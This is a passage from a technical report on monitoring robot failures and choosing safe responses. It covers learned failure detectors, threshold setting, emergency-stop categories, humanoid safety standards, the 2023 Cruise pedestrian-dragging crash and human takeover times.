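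Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe and the fine-tuned Robometer on a physical Franka arm, using 120 runs across six tasks. They measured the chance that a moment after a failure scores higher than a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They report an average of 0.78 for the probe and 0.75 for Robometer, but the probe's six task values average only 0.72. Those values range from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where spills may barely change the image or the activations. When the team left the pouring task out of training, the value for pouring rose to 0.84, which suggests that 20 runs per task are too few for a stable estimate.

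Plan consistency did no better than guessing in the same experiments, scoring 0.48 on whole simulated runs and 0.45 on the arm. These tests left out Sentinel's vision-language model, but they show that a signal that worked well for one kind of policy can fail for another.

Park and colleagues also read internal activations, but they train their detector on failed runs as well. The labels mark only whether a run failed, and the detector learns to find when the run went wrong. Its balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm) was between 91% and 97% on an xArm 6 arm with eight tasks. SAFE's better version reached 99% on familiar cube tasks but 80% on an unfamiliar one.

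They also measured when alarms came relative to the onset of failure. In simulation, their alarms came before the onset by 2% to 8% of the run on average, or 0.6 to 2.4 s in a 30 s run. SAFE's alarms were late by as much as 27% of the run. GPT-5.2 marked the onsets, and human raters agreed with it in 91% of their ratings.

Monitors that read the policy's activations can share the policy's faults, a problem Bansal and colleagues analysed. If the network has not detected that the box slipped, its activations may look like those of a normal lift.

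### Predicted consequences of an action

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, add a prediction of what the proposed action will lead to. They first train a detector on successful and failed runs to score camera images. A second network uses the current image features and the proposed movements to predict the features of a future image. The detector scores both the current and the predicted features, and the system raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

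Across four simulated combinations of policy and task set, ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 80%. Its first alarm came 41% of the way through failed runs on average, with missed failures counted as alarms at the end. With one policy, a baseline called Diff-DAgger raised alarms after 16% of the run, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, close to guessing.

The physical tests used a two-armed robot and 40 evaluation runs per task. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, compared with 69%, 89% and 80% for the best baseline on each task. The advantage is small, and no single baseline was best on all three. ReAP's accuracy and time-weighted scores imply that its alarms in the plate task came about a fifth of the way into failed runs. Some may have come before the robot made its mistake.

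The prediction seems to improve accuracy more than warning time. When the team gave the predictor movements from a different run, its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, so the movements carry information. But with the π0 policy, looking ten control steps ahead instead of one moved the average alarm only slightly earlier, from 46.4% to 46.1% of the way through the run, and looking 30 steps ahead made it later. Combining the two scores brought the average alarm forward to 39.5%, probably because the monitor then had two ways to raise an alarm.

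The predictor added 14 ms to the policy's 67 ms planning time. Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms without letting them affect the robot. This allowed a fair comparison with other monitors on the same runs, but it also means the experiment doesn't show how many failures a timely response would have prevented.

### Camera images alone

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor developed at Siemens that uses only the task instruction and the camera images. It can therefore work with any controller and doesn't depend on the policy's internal features, though a blocked camera may still affect both the monitor and the policy. The monitor learned general visual features from 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, then learned to recognise task phases, failures and completion from a small set of labelled runs.

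Failure detection depended heavily on the number of labelled runs. A four-task test measured average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds. With 52 labelled runs, RoboMonitor scored 46% and Robometer 59%. With 100, RoboMonitor scored 72% and Robometer 68%.

Ajith and colleagues then let the monitor trigger recovery on two physical UR7e arms that packed reels into a tote. In 40 trials, it detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13. In a simulated sorting task, it detected 11 of 12 failures, and the robot recovered from all 11. No false alarm triggered a recovery in either setting. These results are more direct evidence of usefulness than an accuracy score, because the robot acted on the alarms. The team reports that each check took about 0.2 s to compute, but not how long after each failure the alarm came.

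### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Failed runs are scarce and varied, but successful ones are easy to collect. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses successful runs to set an alarm threshold with a known limit on false alarms.

Suppose the warehouse robot completes 99 successful lifts. The designer records the highest score from each lift and sets the threshold at the fifth highest of these 99 values. If the next successful lift comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

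The limit on false alarms holds whatever the shape of the score distribution, but a lower limit requires more successful runs. With n runs, the highest usable threshold is the highest score observed, which limits the false-alarm rate to 1/(n + 1). A 5% limit therefore requires at least 19 successful runs, and a 1% limit at least 99. Agia set a 5% target for the chair task but used only ten calibration runs, which can guarantee a limit of about 9% at best.

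The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 lifts the designer might have collected. For nine out of ten of those sets, the true rate will lie between about 2% and 9%.

Normal scores can vary during a run, for example because grasping is less regular than driving. Park and colleagues therefore let the threshold vary with time:

1. Divide the successful runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, calculate the average score μ(t) and a measure of its spread σ(t) at each moment.
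3. For each run in the second group, find the largest value of (s(t) − μ(t))/σ(t).
4. Choose h so that only the permitted share of these values exceeds it.
5. Set the threshold at μ(t) + h·σ(t).

If h is 2, an average of 0.3 and a spread of 0.1 during the grasp give a threshold of 0.5, while an average of 0.1 and a spread of 0.05 during driving give a threshold of 0.2. With the π0 policy on unfamiliar tasks, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 89%, compared with 71% for a fixed threshold of 0.5. With another policy, OpenVLA, on familiar tasks, the two methods were about equal.

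#### What the guarantee leaves out

Using conformal prediction on successful runs to set the alarm threshold limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the monitor will detect failures. A monitor that produced random scores would satisfy a 5% limit on false alarms and still miss almost every failure.

The limit also depends on exchangeability, which means that the new run could have been any one of the calibration runs. New boxes, different lighting, a moved camera or a retrained policy can break this condition. In the box-closing task, changing the size of the boxes reduced the policy's success rate from 91% to 41%. One baseline monitor, which compared the policy's image features with those from calibration, raised false alarms in 2% of successful runs with the familiar boxes and 100% with the new ones. It measured how unfamiliar the scene was, but the policy often succeeded in unfamiliar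 scenes. The false alarm rate for plan consistency barely changed, from 6% to 7%, but a designer could not have predicted from the calibration runs alone which monitor would stay reliable.

A change can also lower the scores, making false alarms rarer but causing the monitor to miss more failures. This is harder to notice because the monitor raises fewer alarms. Either way, the designer needs new successful runs from the changed conditions before relying on the alarm threshold again.

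### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs with 50 failures, it raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% of its alarms are right. In general, with failure rate p, detection rate D and false alarm rate F, the share of correct alarms is

p·D / (p·D + (1 − p)·F)

The result depends heavily on p. If half of the 1,000 runs fail, as in the tests of Sentinel on the chair and of the progress probes, the same monitor raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct. If the policy improves until only 1% of runs fail, the monitor raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only 8% are correct. Improving the policy therefore makes the same monitor's alarms less credible, and a supervisor may start to ignore them.

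If 5% of runs fail, the false alarm rate must be no more than 4.7% for at least half of the alarms to be correct. Many published results allow a much higher rate. Park and colleagues, for example, average their results over permitted rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. RoboMonitor raised no false alarms in 40 trials, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. With 50 failures in 1,000 runs, that rate would produce about 68 false alarms and 42 correct ones.

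### Choosing the threshold from costs and response time

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor misses more failures and detects the others later, because the score takes longer to reach the higher value. The following table shows this with illustrative values for 1,000 lifts by the warehouse robot, 50 of which fail. "In time" means at least 3 s before a badly held box would fall, because the arm needs 3 s to lower it onto the shelf.

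| Threshold | False alarms | Failures detected | Detected in time | Failures missed | Total alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 190 | 48 | 43 | 2 | 238 | 20% |
| Middle | 95 | 45 | 37 | 5 | 140 | 32% |
| High | 19 | 35 | 16 | 15 | 54 | 65% |

Suppose each alarm loses two minutes, because the robot pauses while someone checks it, and each dropped box loses ten. If we count only detections that come early enough to prevent a drop, the middle threshold gives the least lost time, at 410 minutes. The high threshold loses 54 × 2 + 34 × 10 = 448 minutes, and the low one loses 546, which is more than the 500 minutes lost to 50 dropped boxes with no monitor at all. Counting late detections as prevented drops would wrongly favor the high threshold, at 54 × 2 + 15 × 10 = 258 minutes, compared with 330 for the middle one.

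The designer can apply the same reasoning to each reduction in the threshold, which is worthwhile if it adds fewer than 10/2 = 5 alarms for each additional failure detected in time. Going from high to middle adds 86 alarms and 21 timely detections, or about four alarms per detection. Going from middle to low adds 98 alarms and six timely detections, or about 16 alarms per detection.

A monitor can also be too slow for the response at any threshold. If a vision-language model takes 14 s to answer, it can't trigger a response that has to start within 3 s. Speeding up the response can help as much as improving the monitor. If the arm could lower the box in 1 s, some of the late detections would come in time, and the high threshold might again be the best choice.

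Successful runs are enough to estimate the false alarms in such a table, but the other columns require failed runs in which someone has marked the onset of the failure and the harm. If an alarm stops the robot, no one can tell whether the run would have succeeded. Recording alarms for a while without acting on them, as in the ReAP experiments, avoids this problem, provided that independent protection against physical harm stays active.

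Minutes of lost work are a reasonable measure of the harm from a dropped box, but not from an injury. A learned failure detector can supplement the braking rule that protects people, but it is not a suitable replacement because its threshold allows some failures to be missed.

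## Choosing between restriction, stopping and other responses

When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot's software has to choose a response, and a poor choice can cause more harm than the fault would have. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends scaling the response to the remaining physical margin and the severity of the consequences. Slight uncertainty may call for a second look or a lower speed, while the loss of a safety-critical sensor may require immediate fallback. The survey does not say how to rank the responses in between, and it lists the problem among its open research questions. A designer can still turn the advice into a procedure:

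1. List what the robot can still trust: its sensors, its position, its grip, its brakes and its connection. Strike out every response that depends on something it can't trust.
2. Estimate the time left before harm occurs, and strike out every response that takes longer than that.
3. From the rest, choose the response with the lowest expected harm, including any harm it causes itself. Injury counts before damage, and damage before delay.
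4. Set a deadline for the chosen response, and name the next one in case it fails.

For the warehouse robot at 1.5 m/s, with illustrative values, the options look like this:

| Response | What it depends on | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 0.5 m/s | Sensors facing forward, brakes | 0.8 s |
| Pull the arm into a smaller workspace | Arm position, distance to people | About 1 s |
| Pause with the motors on | Brakes, motor control | 1.05 s |
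| Stop and switch off the motors | Brakes | 1.05 s |
| Set down the load | Grip, a free surface in a known place | 3 s |
| Stop, then back away by 1 m | Sensors facing backward, position | 4.5 s |
| Hand over to a person | Connection, a person who is ready | 5 s or more |

Slowing down does little to protect someone who is already close to the robot. The robot travels 0.95 m while slowing to 0.5 m/s, almost as far as the 1.01 m it needs to stop completely. A lower speed does reduce the risk to people who may appear later.

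### Three faults in the warehouse robot

*The laser scanner stops updating.* Its last reading showed nobody within 5 m. If a person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the gap can shrink by 3.1 m every second, and the robot needs 2.69 m to stop in time. A normal stop is therefore justified if it begins within (5 − 2.69)/3.1 ≈ 0.75 s of the last reading. The monitor raises the alarm when the reading is 0.2 s old, which leaves enough time to stop normally. Step 1 rules out driving on slowly and backing away because both depend on knowing where people are. The robot brakes normally, holds the load still and calls someone if the scanner doesn't recover.

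A 12 kg box starts to slip from a robot's gripper. The arm is holding it 0.9 m above the shelf, nobody is nearby, and the monitor estimates that the box will fall in 4 s. Stopping the arm would leave the box slipping at that height. Setting it down takes 3 s, so the robot does that. Even if only 2 s were left, lowering the box would be the best option, because it would then fall 0.3 m instead of 0.9 m and hit the shelf with about 35 J of energy instead of 106 J.

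*The brakes deliver only 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s².* The aisle is empty, so there is time to restrict the robot's speed. A limit of 0.93 m/s would bring the gap the robot needs from an approaching person back to 2.69 m. But a brake that has lost half its force may lose more, so a sensible designer would set the limit at 0.5 m/s and send the robot to the nearest parking bay on level ground.

Yang and colleagues want each degraded mode to have its own explicit boundary. Here, the boundary would exclude ramps, new tasks and lifts until someone has tested the brakes. Without it, the planner might treat the robot as slow but fully capable and send it down a ramp that its brakes can't handle.

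### Protective stops, emergency stops and stop categories

A protective stop starts automatically when a condition such as a minimum distance is no longer met, and it may happen many times an hour. A person starts an emergency stop by pressing a button. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, treats the button as an addition to other protection, not a substitute, because an emergency stop only works if someone notices the danger and can reach the button.

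Either kind of stop can work in different ways. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories according to when the motors lose power:

| Category | Motor power | What the warehouse robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Mechanical brakes close at full force, and the software can no longer steady the load |
| 1 | On while braking, off at standstill | Slows at 2 m/s² with the load level, then rests on its mechanical brakes |
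| 2 | On throughout | Slows in the same way, then holds its position with the motors |

Category 0 needs no working software, so it is the right choice when the motor control has failed. However, nothing controls how the machine comes to rest. If the warehouse robot had no mechanical brakes and rolling resistance slowed it by only 0.2 m/s², it would roll another 5.6 m after losing power.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so the motors have no power when someone reaches into the machine. A protective stop may also be category 2, provided a safety function checks that the robot stays still and cuts the power if it moves. A category 2 stop suits a robot that pauses to let people pass, since it can continue without restarting its motors.

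### Spot's software stop

According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, Spot's software stop allows power to the motors only while every program on a list keeps confirming permission. A client first sends a configuration that specifies how many of these programs, called endpoints, there should be and how often each must check in. The endpoints then register and start checking in. Changing the configuration clears the registered endpoints and has the same effect as a power-cut command from one of them.

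Each reply from the robot contains a number, which the endpoint must return at the next check-in with every binary digit flipped (1010 becomes 0101). A wrong answer doesn't reset the timer. The exchange shows that the endpoint is running and receiving messages but, like a lease, it doesn't show that anyone is watching.

As with the lifetime of a driving command, a shorter timeout limits how far the robot can travel after an endpoint fails, but with a timeout of 0.5 s, every half-second radio dropout would stop the robot. Spot's required endpoint accepts timeouts of up to 65,530 s, or about 18 hours, which would provide almost no protection. Spot has also been able to run without this service since release 3.3.

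An endpoint chooses among three levels at each check-in. NONE permits motor power without switching it on. CUT removes power immediately, like a category 0 stop. SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes the robot try to stop and sit down before power is removed, much like a category 1 stop. Boston Dynamics encourages developers to use SETTLE_THEN_CUT where possible because a sudden power cut makes the robot drop.

Settling relies on the software that moves the legs. If that software has failed and the robot is kicking, or if a hand is caught in a leg joint, further leg movement is dangerous, so it is better to cut motor power immediately. Spot also has a physical stop button that cuts motor power, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*. The button is on the rear of the robot, so the person pressing it has to be close to the robot when it drops.

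### Robots that fall or support a person

A wheeled robot usually stays upright without power, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to keep its balance. "It can fall over and crush you," Michele Silva, of a safety engineering firm, says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. If a humanoid 1.7 m tall loses power while leaning 5° off vertical and falls like a rigid pole, it reaches the floor in about 1.2 s. Its top lands at √(3gL) ≈ 7 m/s, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the robot's height. A real humanoid's knees would probably fold, but a person standing beside it would still have little time to move.

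Four-legged robots are less likely to fall when stopped, but they still can. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* describes two ways to stop the company's four-legged RBQ. The button on the robot puts the joints into a damped state, in which they resist outside forces but ignore commands, so the robot may sink to the floor. The stop in the app cuts all motor power. The legs don't lock, so on stairs or a slope the robot can slide, roll or fall. Someone who sees that the power is off may therefore approach while the robot can still move.

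Manufacturers are trying different ways to reduce the danger of a robot falling. Neura Robotics says in the Mint article that its 176-pound humanoid first tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself to protect people nearby. Dexmate's robot instead has a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which keeps its centre of mass low. The article cites no test results for either design.

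Choosing a response is harder when the robot is supporting a person. Suppose a care robot is lifting a patient from a bed when one of its force sensors fails. Cutting power could drop the patient or, if the joints lock, leave the patient hanging, possibly with an arm trapped. The better response is probably to hold still under power, then lower the patient back onto the bed using the sensors that still work. If lowering is impossible, the robot has to keep holding the patient until staff arrive, so it needs enough reserve power to do so. Yang and colleagues include stable support, safe unloading and transfer to a human among the possible minimum-risk conditions, but they provide no evidence on how well robots achieve them.

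### Standards for balancing robots

No international safety standard yet covers balancing robots in industry. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and leaves out exoskeletons and robots that people ride. A second part will cover integrating these robots into a workplace.

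Carole Franklin, who leads standards work at the American trade association A3, says in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved in the ISO standard and aim to publish it in about May 2028. A project to adopt the standard in Europe began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

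China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. They also require the robot to update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second and to compute whole-body motion within 20 ms. The speed limit reduces the harm from walking into someone, but a humanoid that loses power can still fall just as fast.

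周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report for Xinhua that China's industry ministry held a consultation from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans to write nine mandatory standards. One would cover ethical design, and others would cover mechanical and electrical safety. Because the standards are still only planned, their requirements for stopping are open.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

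Cruise (2024) filed the resulting investigation report with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it for Cruise and its owner, mainly to examine what Cruise had told the authorities. The report drew on a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into one sequence of events. Some details are missing because Exponent's analysis is public only in redacted form.

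| Time from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The car predicts paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that could meet, but its software doesn't consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 s | The car loses track of her, then recognises her only now and then |
| −0.78 s | She enters the car's lane 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would prevent contact |
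| −0.25 s | The car issues commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly classifies the event as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car reaches a standstill |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a mode in which the car gradually stops |
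| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The car moved again because its software was designed to leave the traffic lane after certain collisions. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car decided to do this because it failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her and had its own position wrong. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but after the collision the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. Exponent reported no hardware or software failure, so it seems the parts worked as designed but the design didn't cover this situation.

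Engineers call the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the driving industry uses the term to mean only a stable, stopped condition, which doesn't guarantee the lowest risk. Pulling over can be sensible after a scrape along the side of the car, but with a person underneath the car, pulling over was far more dangerous than standing still.

The car's software would have needed to weigh both possibilities. Let q be the chance that a person is under the car, K the harm of driving over or dragging them, and c the harm of blocking the lane while someone checks. Moving is justified only if

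q·K < c

If K is 10,000 times c, the chance has to be below 0.01%. The car had braked for an object that could have been a person, hit it and then stopped detecting it, so there was no basis for an estimate that low. After a collision, a person the car can no longer detect should be treated as still present in an unknown place. Step 1 of the procedure would then have ruled out any manoeuvre that required the space under the car to be clear.

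*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car could have avoided dragging the pedestrian by waiting for remote confirmation before moving. This is plausible, because the remote staff saw on video that the pedestrian had been on the hood, and they heard the bumps. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had waited only 0.05 s before moving. Waiting would also have been risky, because another vehicle can hit a car stopped in traffic.

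The car might have continued for up to 100 feet if the wheel slip hadn't triggered a stop. The wheel-slip monitor had no information about the pedestrian, but it was useful because it didn't depend on the cameras and object tracking that had failed.

A warehouse robot that has bumped into something unexpected should stay where it is until a person, or a sensor independent of the one that missed the obstacle, has checked the space around it. But if the robot has pinned someone against a shelf, standing still with the brakes locked would keep the person trapped. In that case the robot should reduce its force, and staff need a way to release the brakes and push it back by hand.

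### Losing the connection

The right response to a lost connection depends on what the robot was using it for. If a remote operator was directly driving the robot, nobody is controlling its motion any more, so it should stop immediately. If its own software was driving and the connection only carried status reports and new tasks, the robot can usually continue for a while with fewer permissions.

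Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* lets a client set a timed sequence of responses to missed check-ins. In its example, Spot records an event after 10 s without a check-in, starts returning by itself after 15 s, switches off its motors after 25 s and shuts down completely after 60 s. The service left its test phase with release 4.1.0, and Spot, its tablet and the fleet software Orbit now use it, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*.

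The example illustrates the format, but it would be a poor setting for many sites. Only ten seconds separate the start of the return from the motor shutdown, so a robot walking at 1 m/s would get about 10 m before stopping, perhaps on a staircase. Each step needs enough time to finish before the next one begins. For the warehouse robot, a designer might choose:

- after 1 s, slow to 0.5 m/s and refuse new tasks;
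- after 10 s, set down the load if a free surface is within reach;
- after 30 s, drive to the nearest parking bay on the map stored in the robot;
- after 5 min, switch off the motors if the robot is parked.

The third step is suitable only while the robot's sensors and position estimate work. The bays also need room for every robot that may head there, because one network failure can affect all the robots, as it can strand a fleet of driverless cars.

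Changes of control can remove this protection. A client may tie its Spot policy to its lease, and the policy disappears when the robot issues a newer lease. By default, the new holder gets a policy that only marks its lease as stale after a timeout. A developer therefore has to ensure that every program that can take control sets its own response to a lost connection.

### The cost of needless stops

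Suppose people crossing the aisle cause 30 protective stops an hour, and each one delays the warehouse robot by 6 s. The robot then loses three minutes an hour, or 5% of its working time. If each restart also required a person who took two minutes to arrive, the waiting alone would fill the hour. Automatic restart after a person has walked past is therefore almost necessary, provided the scanner shows that the aisle is clear again.

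Stopping a robot can also create danger. Rainbow Robotics warns that repeated unnecessary use of the RBQ's emergency button can increase risk because the robot loses its controlled stability. A stopped warehouse robot may block an emergency exit, and a raised load swings each time the robot carrying it brakes.

A cheaper first response allows a more sensitive monitor. In the example of 1,000 lifts, each alarm cost two minutes because a person checked the robot, and the middle threshold lost the least time. Suppose the arm instead holds still and looks at the box again with its own camera. If this takes half a minute and prevents the same drops, the low threshold becomes the best:

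| Threshold | Alarms × 0.5 min | Drops not prevented × 10 min | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 119 min | 70 min | 189 min |
| Middle | 70 min | 130 min | 200 min |
| High | 27 min | 340 min | 367 min |

The result depends on the second look being fast enough. If a box will fall in 4 s, there is only one second to check it before the arm has to start lowering it.

### Resuming after a stop

A robot should resume only after the cause of the interruption has been resolved and its authority to operate has been renewed. Depending on the fault, Yang and colleagues suggest taking another look at the scene, trying a new grasp, recalibrating, replacing a part or having a human carry out an inspection. Whoever renews the authority should specify which cause the renewal covers. Otherwise, a supervisor who confirms that the aisle is clear may also unintentionally approve driving with weak brakes.

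Industrial robots often split a restart into several steps. Universal Robots' *Stop recovery* lists separate commands to close the safety message, restart the safety system, switch on power, release the brakes and start the program. These steps give a person several chances to notice a problem, but a script can send all five commands without checking anything in between.

In that sequence, the program restarts from the beginning. If the warehouse robot did this after stopping halfway through a lift, it would reach for a box it was already holding. The new plan therefore has to start from the robot's current state.

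Automatic retries are useful only while they are likely to work. Suppose 80% of failed grasps have a passing cause, such as a poor approach angle, and a retry succeeds nine times out of ten. The other 20% have a lasting cause, such as a torn suction cup, and retries never succeed. The first retry has a 72% chance of success. If it fails, a lasting cause becomes much more likely, and the second retry has only a 26% chance. A third would have about a 3% chance, so a limit of two retries is reasonable here.

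Each retry also adds wear and contact with the box. The software should save the retry count across program restarts, or each restart will reset it to zero.

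## Giving the human a role that a person can perform

The warehouse robot calls a person when its second retry fails. The admission step escalates a box with a hazard label to the shift supervisor, and when the robot is stuck in a blocked aisle, its planner offers control to somebody at a screen. These arrangements work only if the people involved can do what the design assumes.

### Six conditions for a successful intervention

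Suppose the robot's scanner and software both miss a worker crouching in the aisle while a supervisor watches the robot on a screen. The supervisor can prevent a collision only if six conditions hold:

| The supervisor must | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The supervisor is looking at another robot's camera |
| Understand it | The supervisor assumes that the robot has detected the worker and is about to slow down |
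| Be allowed to act | The supervisor's login permits viewing but not stopping |
| Have a control that works | The stop command passes through a planner that has crashed |
| Have enough time | The robot is 1 m from the worker when the supervisor sees the danger |
| Be willing to act | The last unnecessary stop earned the supervisor a reprimand |

If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 74% of the time. In practice the conditions are linked, since a tired supervisor notices less and decides more slowly. But improving one condition doesn't make up for the failure of another, so a better stop button doesn't help a supervisor who hasn't seen the worker.

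The list combines two accounts of human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions for effective oversight. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which people lose when exhausted or when a job is so dull that their attention drifts. Fitting intentions mean that the person wants to reduce the risk.

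*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) starts from what the person does. To monitor a system, people need available information that they can detect and interpret correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and an understanding of the situation, and the action must be feasible at that moment.

### Where the accounts differ

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Sterz and colleagues judge it by the supervisor's position, so a supervisor who meets their four conditions is effective even if the robot never fails. These conditions are useful to a designer because they can be checked before an accident. Results are a better test of whether the conditions were enough, but they take a long time to collect because serious failures are rare.

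The accounts also treat the burden of intervening differently. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a pseudo-option, such as a broken stop button, from a real but unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line. An unattractive option still gives the person causal power. Gaube and colleagues count cost and effort as part of whether an intervention is feasible. Their view fits the warehouse better, because a supervisor who expects to lose twenty minutes with each stop will hesitate to intervene.

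People avoid an emergency stop because restarting is slow, so they let a process they have doubts about continue. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes a third option, a temporary change after which the automation resumes. The supervisor might pause the warehouse robot until a group has passed, steer it around a spill, or lower its speed limit for ten minutes.

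One of Herrmann's examples is the automatic brake in lorries. It sometimes brakes needlessly when a car joins the motorway just ahead, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the brake briefly and then restored it would solve this problem. It is sensible to use timers only to restore protection, not to remove it. A timer that ended a robot's pause would be dangerous, because the robot would start moving again whether or not the aisle was clear.

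Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as an ongoing process, but Herrmann thinks it should be necessary only at particular times or on particular occasions, and that the organisation should change the system if people have to intervene routinely. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet derived the requirements for such interfaces from empirical studies or built a complete one. The proposal is plausible but still needs testing.

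### A budget of two seconds

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 1.5 m/s and is 4 m from a person who is standing still. It needs 1.01 m to stop, including the 0.3 s before the brakes engage. The supervisor therefore has

(4 − 1.01)/1.5 ≈ 2.0 s

to notice the person, decide that the robot isn't going to stop, and press the button. If the video is 0.2 s old, 1.8 s remain.

If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the two close the gap at 3.1 m/s and the robot needs 2.69 m. The budget falls to (4 − 2.69)/3.1 ≈ 0.4 s, and the video delay uses up half of that.

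Driving the robot more slowly gives the supervisor more time. At 0.5 m/s the robot needs only 0.21 m to stop, which leaves the supervisor about 7.6 s if the person stands still. If the person is approaching, the supervisor still has only 1.4 s, because the person's movement now accounts for most of the closing speed.

### Measured takeover times

Research on partly automated cars provides many measurements to compare with this budget. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, a driver had to take control from the automation after an alert or a critical event on the road. Takeover time was the interval from that alert or event to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

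The studies yielded 520 average times, one for each group and experimental condition. These ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with an overall average of 2.72 s and a standard deviation of 1.45 s. Urgency made a large difference:

| Urgency | Condition averages | Mean of these averages | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 83 | 3.95 s | 2.35 s |
| Medium | 114 | 3.03 s | 1.32 s |
| High (at most 8 s to a collision, or an instruction to react as fast as possible) | 295 | 2.25 s | 0.81 s |

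Even the average for urgent cases is longer than the 2 s the supervisor has. If the supervisor pressed the button after 2.25 s, the robot would hit the person at about 1.2 m/s. At the overall average of 2.72 s, the robot would reach the person before the supervisor pressed the button.

People also take more time when they have it. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, drivers given a 60 s countdown took over after 19.8 s on average. That figure reflects their choice as much as their ability, so designers shouldn't treat the slowest averages as the fastest that people can respond.

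#### Differences between individuals

The standard deviations in the table show how much group averages vary, and individuals vary more. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some participants may have been much slower than their group's average, and that collisions come from these outliers. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites work by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s. Because of this variation, Eriksson and Stanton argued for reporting whole distributions.

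A rough estimate of the effect of slow responses assumes that supervisors' response times have a mean of 2.25 s, a standard deviation of 0.8 s and a log-normal distribution, which has a longer tail on the slow side. About 43% of supervisors would press the button within 2 s, but the slowest 1% would need more than about 4.7 s. To give 99 in 100 enough time, the danger would have to be apparent at 8.1 m instead of 4 m.

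#### From drivers to robot supervisors

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and almost all the others used a driving simulator. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) notes that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. It also cites 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s. If those drivers were test drivers who expected to intervene, they were probably faster than an ordinary supervisor would be.

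A warehouse supervisor can press a button faster than a driver can move hands and feet back to the wheel and pedals. But seeing the problem is harder for the supervisor, who depends on a camera view and may be watching several robots. It is unclear which difference is larger. Takeover time also measures only how soon people respond, not whether they respond correctly.

### Which tasks belong to automatic protection

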